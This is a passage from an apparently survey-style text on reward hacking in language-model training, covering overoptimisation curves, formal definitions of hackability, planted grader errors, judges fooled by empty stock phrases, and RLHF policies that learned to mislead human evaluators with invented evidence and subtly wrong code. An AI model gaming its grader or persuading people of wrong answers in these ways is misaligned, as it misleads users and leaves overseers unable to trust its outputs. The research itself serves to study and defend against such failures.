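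Agents trained with a finished reward model did not do significantly better in any game than in the original setup, and they did much worse in three (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye). This happened even though a finished model should make learning easier by giving the agent good guidance from the first step.

The labels for these reward models came from a program that compared clips by the actual game score, so human mistakes can't explain the failure. Ibarz and colleagues also found that the reward models fitted their data well. The most likely explanation is that each reward model had learned from its original agent's behaviour, and the new agent, starting from scratch, reached situations that the original one had not. When Ibarz and colleagues kept collecting labels, such drops were only temporary. The three games were also the hardest to explore, and the published curves show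 a single run of each, so the experiment can't establish how often frozen reward models fail.

### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how true reward changes as optimisation continues. Human judgements of every policy at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT instead and treated its scores, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always in favour of the answer with the higher gold score, so the labels contained no random errors.

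They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy, either with best-of-n or with reinforcement learning, and tracked both rewards. The proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward rose, peaked and fell, and two formulas fitted it well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b log d)

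Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward is 0 at the start, and log is the natural logarithm. The coefficient a describes the early gains, and b describes how quickly they fade. Both depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and d is its square root. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold reward is d − 0.25d². It peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 and an n of about 148. With 60,000 samples, the gold reward falls to 0.66. It returns to zero at d = 4, where n is about 24 million and the chosen answer is no better than a single random one.

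Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. This is stronger evidence than a good fit alone, since many formulas can fit data the researchers have already seen.

The reinforcement learning formula falls more gently after its peak than the best-of-n formula does. With the same illustrative coefficients, it peaks at d = e³ ≈ 20 and returns to zero at d = e⁴ ≈ 55. It can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be far too loose or too strict for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike.

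Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so the policy could move further from its starting point before the gold reward fell. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, even large proxies predicted little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave a clear improvement, but repeating the same ones four times did not. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

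Most of these reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, it had the same effect as stopping training early. The policy settled closer to its starting point, but its gold reward was no higher than that of an unpenalised policy at the same distance. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. If it holds generally, a KL penalty can stop a policy before its gold reward falls, but can't raise the maximum gold reward it reaches.

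The selection argument explains only part of these curves. Gao and colleagues suggest that it explains why gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward, and that the later decline comes from outputs unlike the proxy's training data. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that errors on such outputs correlate with low quality, though they can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors. Wang and colleagues report in their survey that this rise and fall in gold reward recurs across training methods and model sizes.

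The gold model is only a reward model. Unlike a human rater, it scores long answers as easily as short ones and always gives the same answer the same score. Any mistakes it shares with the proxies count as correct. The curves therefore measure the gap between a proxy and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want.

### How much the amount of data matters

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a paper from September, propose one. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and a prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, no policy can improve the average true reward by more than

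σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so a policy can do no better than choose the best of about 2pM normal draws. The expected maximum of N such draws grows roughly as σ√(2 log N). The KL limit sets a separate ceiling of σ√(2K), and the lower of the two ceilings applies.

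Suppose p = 0.01. With 3,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 4.1, so the gain can't exceed 2.9σ, and a KL limit above 4.1 doesn't raise this ceiling. With 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 8.7 and the ceiling is 4.2σ. A hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by less than half. For best-of-n, the useful number of samples rises from about 165 to about 16,000, roughly in proportion to the data. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the formula is more useful for adjusting a KL limit as data grow than for choosing the initial limit.

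Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of M using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward each reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M.

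The steeply diminishing returns are therefore well supported in this setting, but the exact formula is less certain. A curve in plain log M explained 99.0%, and the two formulas are hard to tell apart over this range of M. Aouad and colleagues also repeated the experiment with random errors that changed 33.6% of the labels. The trend held, but the fit dropped to between 94.7% and 96.3%, below the 97% to 99% reported in the abstract. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted slightly better. All the labels came from the gold model, and the researchers did not train a policy. They optimised by choosing among, or reweighting, answers that a fixed model had already written.

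The theory also doesn't explain why the gold reward falls after its peak. The reward model in the proofs gives each response its expected true reward given the labels, so a response the labels give no information about gets an average score. Optimising further against this model can't reduce the expected true reward. Real reward models give high scores to unfamiliar outputs, and this presumably starts the decline.

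### What makes a reward hackable?

In these experiments, "worse" means either worse than the peak or worse than the start. Researchers have tried to define reward hacking precisely enough to prove when it can happen.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) compare how two reward functions rank policies. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies where the first scores higher on the proxy and the second scores higher on the true reward. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

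In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair of reward functions is hackable, because the proxy gives a higher reward for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the true reward is lower. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, provided that the robot either always or never cleans a given room.

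But suppose it can clean a room some of the time. One policy cleans only the attic, on 60% of days, and earns 0.6 from both rewards. Another cleans the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day, and earns 0.5 from the proxy and 1.5 from the true reward. The first policy scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward, so the pair of rewards is now hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can choose actions at random, as language models do when they generate text, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This holds even among policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy. It also holds under a KL limit, because the theorem applies to any set of policies that includes all small variations on one of its members, and the policies near a language model's starting point form such a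 set.

Practically every learned reward model is hackable in this sense. We can infer little from this about how likely or serious the harm is, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. It counts even cases where the proxy's only fault is missing a large benefit, such as when a robot washes dishes but could solve climate change. They recommend restricting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and checking a policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it.

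*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on how developers choose proxies in practice. It considers a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that a base policy produces. For a language model, the base policy is the starting model. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy.

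One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally, because faster traffic gets them to their destinations sooner. But a policy that optimised average speed used its own cars to block the on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway moving freely but meant that the cars on the ramps never arrived.

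*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of hacking less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. In the best-of-n example, the proxy and gold reward are hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense before any sampling, because the gold reward falls as d goes from 2 to 4 while the proxy keeps rising. Overoptimisation begins at d = 2. Hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense begins only beyond d = 4, where the policy is worse than the one it started from.

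### Which penalty the definitions support

The correlation-based definition leads to a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

The chi-squared divergence, χ², also measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, taken over the new policy's outputs, minus 1.

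With a correlation of r = 0.8, the square root of 1 − r² is 0.6. If the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4 for the same proxy gain, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the policy may have got worse. A developer can therefore train on the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ², and the penalty should be stronger when the correlation is weaker. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition and bound.

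Chi-squared divergence differs from KL divergence mainly in how it treats outputs that were once very rare. For an output that has become 20 times as likely, the KL term is log 20 ≈ 3 and the chi-squared term is 19. For one that has become a million times as likely, the terms are 13.8 and 999,999. In the heavy-tailed example above, as the policy turns to more extreme errors, the KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.0024 while the chi-squared divergence rises from about 91,000 to about 9 million. A chi-squared penalty would therefore prevent these policies, which a KL penalty allows.

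Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend penalising changes in the situations a policy reaches, as well as in the actions it takes. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one answer, but they differ when an AI system takes many steps. In a simulation of diabetes care where the proxy rewarded saving money on insulin, a policy could stay close to the base policy's actions by giving slightly less insulin at each step, and still drive blood glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on actions alone can't in general guarantee an improvement in such settings.

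In a diabetes simulation, the base policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands). Training without any penalty lowered it to −599. With the best action-based KL penalty, it was −73.4. A chi-squared penalty on situations and actions raised it to −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward itself.

The chi-squared penalty's advantage over the KL penalty was much smaller for a language model, with a larger reward model used in place of the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The KL penalty gave 16.81 and the chi-squared penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty, so most of the benefit came from using either penalty at all.

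For these figures, the researchers picked the best penalty strength for each method by looking at the true reward, which a developer can't do. The theory gives a strength, but it depends on r, and estimating r takes trusted labels on a sample of the base policy's outputs.

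## Why do some grading errors wreck training while others only slow it?

Random grading errors mostly slow training. Errors tied to a feature of the output can do much more harm, because the policy can learn to produce that feature. Suppose a policy's ordinary attempts at a set of problems are right half the time, and the grader grades all of them accurately. But 1% of outputs have a feature, such as a particular opening phrase, that makes the grader accept them whatever else they contain, and only a tenth of those outputs are right. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the odds that an output has the feature, while ordinary attempts get no better or worse.

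| Round | Outputs with the feature | Measured reward | True accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.505 | 0.496 | 2% |
| 3 | 7% | 0.54 | 0.47 | 13% |
| 5 | 24% | 0.62 | 0.40 | 37% |
| 7 | 56% | 0.78 | 0.27 | 70% |

A developer who audited this grader before training would have found that it accepted about 2% of wrong outputs. After seven rounds, the grader's rule is the same, but it accepts 70% of wrong outputs because the policy now writes different outputs. J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, falls from 0.98 to 0.30. Because J stays positive, the theory for random errors predicts that accuracy will rise throughout.

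The outcome depends heavily on the assumption that only the feature spreads, because right answers without the feature also earn the full reward. If those answers and the outputs with the feature both doubled their odds against wrong answers without the feature each round, accuracy after seven rounds would be 97%, and only 2% of outputs would have the feature. The damage in the table therefore comes from a policy that learns the feature faster than the task. This is often plausible, since the same phrase works for every question, while the right answer varies.

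A grading error is systematic if it depends on a property of the question or output. A systematic error is exploitable if it also raises the policy's reward and the policy can produce the property often enough for training to reinforce it.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of random and systematic errors planted in a grader. The researchers trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so they could train with a faulty copy of the checker and measure true accuracy with the original. Training used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and ran for 500 steps, each with 64 new questions and four answers per question.

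Some graders flipped verdicts at random. Others rejected correct answers written in a certain format or language, accepted wrong answers close to the correct one, or accepted any output containing a chosen keyword, such as a polite opening word or the name of a programming language. The table gives the share of 500 new sums that each model solved on the first attempt.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
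|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No error | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with the polite keyword | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with the programming keyword | 0.6% | 2.0% |

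Egashira and colleagues sort the runs with faulty graders into three outcomes. In one, which they call a delay, true accuracy lags behind the run with the correct grader but ends at a similar level. Random errors and systematic false negatives caused delays. The label fits poorly for OLMo with half its right answers rejected, since it was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps.

The grader that accepted approximate answers caused a plateau, in which accuracy rises and then levels off below the clean run. By about step 50, the grader's false-positive rate was close to 100%. Nearly every answer then earned the reward, so few scored differently from the others in their group, and training had little left to reinforce.

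In a collapse, accuracy eventually falls, often to almost nothing. The programming keyword left both models far worse than before training. A collapsed model can also fail even when it gets many attempts, which a first-attempt score can't show. With 16 attempts at each sum, the Qwen model trained with the programming keyword solved only 4.0% at least once. The Qwen model trained with the polite keyword solved 90.0%, almost the same as the 91.0% for the model with a correct grader, so it could still do the sums, but less reliably.

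The researchers got the same three outcomes when they repeated the main runs with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Few results on faulty graders have this much support, though every run used the same kind of arithmetic.

### Why one keyword did so much more harm

In both keyword runs, the grader rewarded a word, but training reinforced the whole way of answering that came with it. With the polite keyword, the policy opened with the word and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. With the programming keyword, it wrote a short program followed by an arbitrary number presented as the program's output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

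Egashira and colleagues measure whether that way of answering helps with the task using a quantity they call conditional advantage:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over the outputs y that contain t

Here t is the keyword, and A*(y) is the advantage that a correct grader would give the output. This advantage is the output's true reward minus the average for that question, divided by the standard deviation. C(t) is positive if outputs with the keyword are right more often than other outputs. In the opening illustration, outputs with the feature are right 10% of the time, the average is 49.6% and the standard deviation is 0.5. If we treat all the outputs as one group, the conditional advantage is (0.1 − 0.496)/0.5 ≈ −0.79.

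They also measured how often the untrained model produced each keyword. To see how the two quantities combine, they trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase that the grader always accepted. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's outputs. Four of these runs show the pattern.

| Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the policy learned to do |
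|---|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | Use the phrase within correct working |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | Use the phrase within correct working |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | Repeat the instructions and give no answer |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | Answer correctly without the phrase |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to spread along with correct answers and cause a plateau, even if they were rare at first. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common but did little harm if they were rare. A rare phrase earns few rewards, while correct answers without it earn many, so the policy can learn the task before the phrase spreads. This evidence suggests that the feature in the opening illustration, which has a frequency of 1% and a strongly negative conditional advantage, would fade more often than it would double. But the evidence covers a narrow range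 of frequencies, with one run per phrase, so it gives no reliable threshold.

Initial frequency depends on the policy as well as the grader. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, it never produced the programming keyword, so the planted error that had ruined the other two models had no effect. But the grader that accepted approximate answers caused a collapse at most settings, whereas the untuned models had only levelled off with it.

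An exploit also has to earn more reward than solving the task. When the grader accepted the programming keyword only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the keyword, and accuracy was close to that of a clean run. An output that is nearly always wrong but passes half the time gets an average reward of about 0.5, so a policy that solves more than half the sums gets more reward by solving them.

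A grader's overall error rate does not predict well whether its errors will wreck training or only slow it. Egashira and colleagues took the grader that accepted answers within a set distance of the truth and made it accept wrong answers on only one side, either too high or too low. The new grader accepted fewer wrong answers, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. This is probably because accepting errors on both sides leaves the policy aiming at the right answer, while accepting them on one side rewards it for consistently overshooting or undershooting.

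Some systematic errors, like those of the leaky test suites described earlier, are hard to exploit. A grader that accepted wrong answers within a certain length range mostly just slowed training, and its false-positive rate usually stayed below 30%, although wider length ranges were easier to hit and did more harm. Wrong answer keys are another example. Gupta and Joshi report that in the study that used a model's own mistakes as labels, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the labels replaced and by 9.8 points with all of them replaced. This is a real loss but not a collapse, probably because a wrong answer to one question seldom earns a reward on the next.

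### How accepted errors feed their own growth

The keyword experiments show which errors spread, but not why they can speed up as they spread. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for this. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training on pass/fail checks.) They assume that the grader never rejects a right answer, so everything it accepts is either a right answer or an accepted error. Let p be the share of outputs that the grader accepts, and q the share of those that are wrong. Training changes the log-odds of q at the rate

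d/dt log[q/(1 − q)] = p (h − g) · [(1 − q)g + q h]

Here g is the direction of parameter change that raises the log-probability of right answers fastest, and h is the same for accepted errors. The length of each vector is the rate of increase. The expression in square brackets is the training update, up to a factor of p. It averages g and h, weighted by how often each kind of output earns the reward.

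If the two directions are perpendicular, so that learning one kind of output has no direct effect on the other, the rate is p[q|h|² − (1 − q)|g|²]. When h and g are equally long, errors gain on correct outputs only once they make up more than half of accepted outputs. If h is longer because the errors are easier to learn, the threshold falls to 20% when h is twice as long as g and 10% when it is three times as long. A larger q makes the next update favour the errors more, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias. They note that this feedback can weaken or reverse because g and h change as the model learns.

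When the update direction that teaches the task is related to the one that teaches errors the grader accepts, learning the task can itself make those errors more or less likely. Moya and colleagues call this effect leakage. For instance, an update that favours right answers over wrong answers the grader rejects may also favour wrong answers it accepts over right ones.

True accuracy is p(1 − q), where p is the share of answers the grader accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Accuracy can therefore rise even as q grows, if p grows enough. If p goes from 50% to 80% while q goes from 10% to 30%, accuracy rises from 45% to 56%. If q instead reaches 50%, accuracy falls to 40%. In a simulation, reward and accuracy both improved when q started at 10%. When q started at 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and when q started at 50%, accuracy fell from the beginning.

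Moya and colleagues also tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on replacing a sequence of digits according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying the hint always earned the reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mix of 30% right answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the grader rejects. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were right. The experiment shows the mechanism clearly (the curves average five seeds), but it is weak evidence of how often policies discover exploits, since the researchers had taught the model this exploit beforehand.

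### How much trusted grading prevents a collapse

Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional correct grading could repair the damage by replacing the faulty grader with the exact checker at regular intervals. Using the checker every 10 steps turned plateaus into something close to delays. With the programming keyword, the same schedule only slightly slowed the collapse, and the exact checker had to be used every second step to prevent it.

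A collapse may take much more correction than a plateau because the effects of faulty steps compound. Suppose each faulty step doubled the odds of the exploit. If only one step in ten were trusted, it would have to cut those odds by a factor of 512 (2⁹) to cancel the other nine. If every second step were trusted, a factor of 2 would be enough. A plateau needs less correction because the policy has stopped improving but isn't learning to give wrong answers.

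In most cases, the policy kept using the keyword even when trusted grading restored its accuracy, and learned to combine the keyword with correct working. The faulty grader then accepted every output, so its false-positive rate reached 100% and it had no further effect on training. The policy learned only on the steps with trusted grading.

Moya and colleagues used trusted labels more sparingly. At each step, a trusted source labels some of the accepted outputs as right or wrong. The training program uses these labels to estimate which parameter changes make accepted errors more likely, and reverses those changes to get a correction. It removes any part of the correction that would change the total acceptance rate, then applies the rest. To a first approximation, the probability that the accepted errors lose goes to right answers.

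In the digit task, labelling every accepted output gave 97.2% accuracy, and labelling a quarter of them gave 95.2%. This suggests that a few trusted labels at every step can work better than an occasional fully trusted step, though the two studies used different tasks and models. The digit task also had only one exploit, copying the hint, so the program could apply what it learned from each labelled example to all the others. Moya and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the policy produces, so any kind of error the audits miss could become more common.

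### Model judges that accept empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a grading error that nobody planted. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, using a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to judge whether each answer matched a reference answer. During training, the smaller model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or less). When the researchers tested the trained model on 5,000 other questions, about 94% of its outputs were the same stock phrase with no answer after it. The judge rated about 90% of the outputs that contained no answer as correct. KL divergence surged during training despite a weak KL penalty.

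Zhao and colleagues gave ten content-free responses to a range of judges, using questions from five benchmarks. On average, Llama3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for current judges. On real answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did, so ordinary accuracy doesn't protect a judge from accepting empty responses.

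Larger judges weren't safer either. Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 12.6% of the empty responses, far fewer than the 72-billion-parameter version. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large model tends to solve the problem itself and compare the reference answer with its own solution instead of the response it is supposed to grade. Removing the question from the judge's input cut the large model's acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, which supports this explanation. On more general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judges often need the question to grade those answers at all.

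A weakness like this doesn't always cause a collapse. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a policy trained against a model judge on maths problems collapsed in 5 of 10 runs with different random seeds. It mostly collapsed onto empty outputs, within about 170 steps. At that rate, a single run would show no collapse half the time, and three runs would all show none one time in eight. Chance matters because the policy must first produce an output that the judge wrongly accepts. The risk therefore depends on how often the policy produces such outputs and how often the judge accepts them, an assumption that *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) makes in its tests.

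Researchers have tried to make judges harder to fool by training them on examples of empty answers they should reject. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 such examples, each only the first sentence of a solution, to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on both sets accepted 0.1% of empty answers and still agreed with human graders on real ones. The ordinary examples account for much of this resistance, since a judge trained on them alone accepted only 1.1%. Zhao and colleagues tested the judge on fixed responses and did not train a policy against it.

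The paper on the ten-seed experiment also reports a test of hardening during training, which reduced the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, so much of the drop in the average came from runs that would otherwise have gone badly wrong. However, a search for new weaknesses found responses that the hardened judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The hardening removed the exploits that this policy tended to find, but a different policy or a longer run might find others.

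It is uncertain how well these findings apply to other systems. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 of which used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, few policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from one random seed or one pairing of policy and judge. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training. The reliance on Qwen matters because model families respond differently. In one experiment, researchers first trained six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six, both Qwen models, then learned to cheat so much that their true reward collapsed, while Llama-3.1-8B cheated little or not at all.

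### Why rejecting right answers usually does less harm

If a grader makes only false negatives, every output it rewards is correct, so measured reward can't exceed true accuracy and a policy can score high only by solving the task. If the grader makes only false positives, it rewards every correct output but also some wrong ones, and a policy that produces only those wrong outputs can score 100% with zero accuracy.

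A policy can often get around a systematic false negative by giving the right answer in another form. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the grader rejected every answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at the math problems, but later than they did with a correct grader. Their accuracy recovered, but their answers became less useful to English-speaking users.

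Real graders give similar results. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a rule-based maths checker rejected 226,000 answers, but 38.5% of them were correct and had often been rejected for using a different notation or format. Fixing such errors raised the final score only from 51.8 to 54.5.

This affects the choice of grader, because rule-based checkers tend to reject right answers while model judges tend to accept wrong ones. On the benchmark MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. A developer who switches to a judge to avoid the checker's rejections may therefore introduce a more dangerous error, if the policy can learn to trigger it. There are exceptions, such as a reward model for maths that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right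 ones.

False negatives do more harm when the policy has no other way to give a right answer. If a grader rejects every answer in some subject, the policy earns no reward there and learns nothing about it. The result can be worse if the policy is also allowed to decline. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions from memory or abstain. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The policy trained with that judge refused 98% of new questions of that kind, presumably because abstaining had earned more reward than answering.

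In the same experiments, when the judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy memorised it, so these false positives affected only the questions they belonged to. The false negatives applied to a recognisable category, so the policy generalised from them to new questions, which reversed the usual asymmetry. Yue and Vance report that the overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the loss.

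## What happens when feedback rewards looking right over being right?

Someone reading medical advice can tell whether it is detailed, confident and in line with their own opinion, but often can't tell whether it is true. A reward model trained on such judgements gives higher scores to answers with those three qualities, much as the summarisation reward model gave higher scores to copied sentences. Training a language model on these scores then makes the same qualities more common in its answers, right or wrong.

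Suppose graders compare four answers to a question. Each answer is either right or wrong, and either convincing or unconvincing. The graders' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Being convincing adds 1.5 to an answer's score, and being right adds 0.5 because graders notice some mistakes.

| Answers compared | Most graders choose | What the reward model learns to credit |
|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing, right but unconvincing | The convincing one (82%) | Appearance |
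| Right and convincing, wrong but convincing | The right one (62%) | Correctness |
| Right and convincing, wrong and unconvincing | The right one (88%) | Both, without telling them apart |
| Right but unconvincing, wrong but convincing | The wrong one (73%) | Appearance over correctness |
| Right but unconvincing, wrong and unconvincing | The right one (62%) | Correctness |
| Wrong but convincing, wrong and unconvincing | The convincing one (82%) | Appearance, in a wrong answer |

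Most graders choose a wrong answer over a right one only when the wrong answer is convincing and the right one isn't, so an audit that checked labels against an answer key would flag only that comparison. But graders' choices between two wrong answers are also harmful to train on. Graders favour the convincing one by more than four to one, although the unconvincing one is safer because a reader is more likely to reject it.

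Suppose a developer trains a policy on these scores with the KL-penalised objective and β = 0.5. At the start, half of its answers are right, half are convincing, and the two properties are unrelated. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(0.5/0.5), or 2.7, and the odds of a convincing one by e^(1.5/0.5), or 20. Accuracy rises from 50% to 73%, but the share of wrong answers that are convincing rises from 50% to 95%. Answers that are both wrong and convincing therefore still make up about a quarter of all answers. If graders couldn't detect mistakes at all, accuracy would stay at 50% and convincing mistakes would nearly double, from 25% to 48% of all answers.

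Some reward models do score confident answers higher in this way. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the reward. In one set, the exploiting answer leaves out hedges, the phrases that express uncertainty. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scored the good answer higher in only 21% of these pairs, and FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-8B in 40%. Across all types of pair, each of the eight models averaged between 68% and 84%, so the preference for unhedged answers is specific to some models and doesn't reflect poor accuracy overall.

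### Do people approve more wrong answers after RLHF?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on human evaluators. In their reading task, a policy built on Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. In their programming task, a policy built on Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs. The dataset had an average of 34 tests per problem, and a program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem.

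The researchers ran the reading experiment with two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on human judgements of arguments about such passages, and the general one on data from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average. This reward correlated with human verdicts almost as strongly (0.59) as human verdicts did with each other (0.63).

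Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the reading answers, with the passage on screen and three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts, and nobody knew whether an output came from the policy before or after training.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
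|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. With the task-specific reward, the readers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The figures for approved wrong outputs cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

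The outputs suggest how the policy misled people. On the reading task, both the starting model and the trained policy invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained policy's inventions more believable. The trained policy's arguments also stayed consistent, whereas the starting model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. On the programming task, the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while some of the trained policy's passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The trained policy's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up reading the code and relied on their tests. They accepted one program that failed nearly three-quarters of the dataset's tests.

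As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same models on the true reward and repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the 250 questions. This time correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators' approval of wrong outputs increased far less than under the flawed rewards. The reading policy's arguments were generally unconvincing, because training had not rewarded the arguments, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. This is good evidence that the wrong answers became persuasive because of the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

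### A judge that never saw the story

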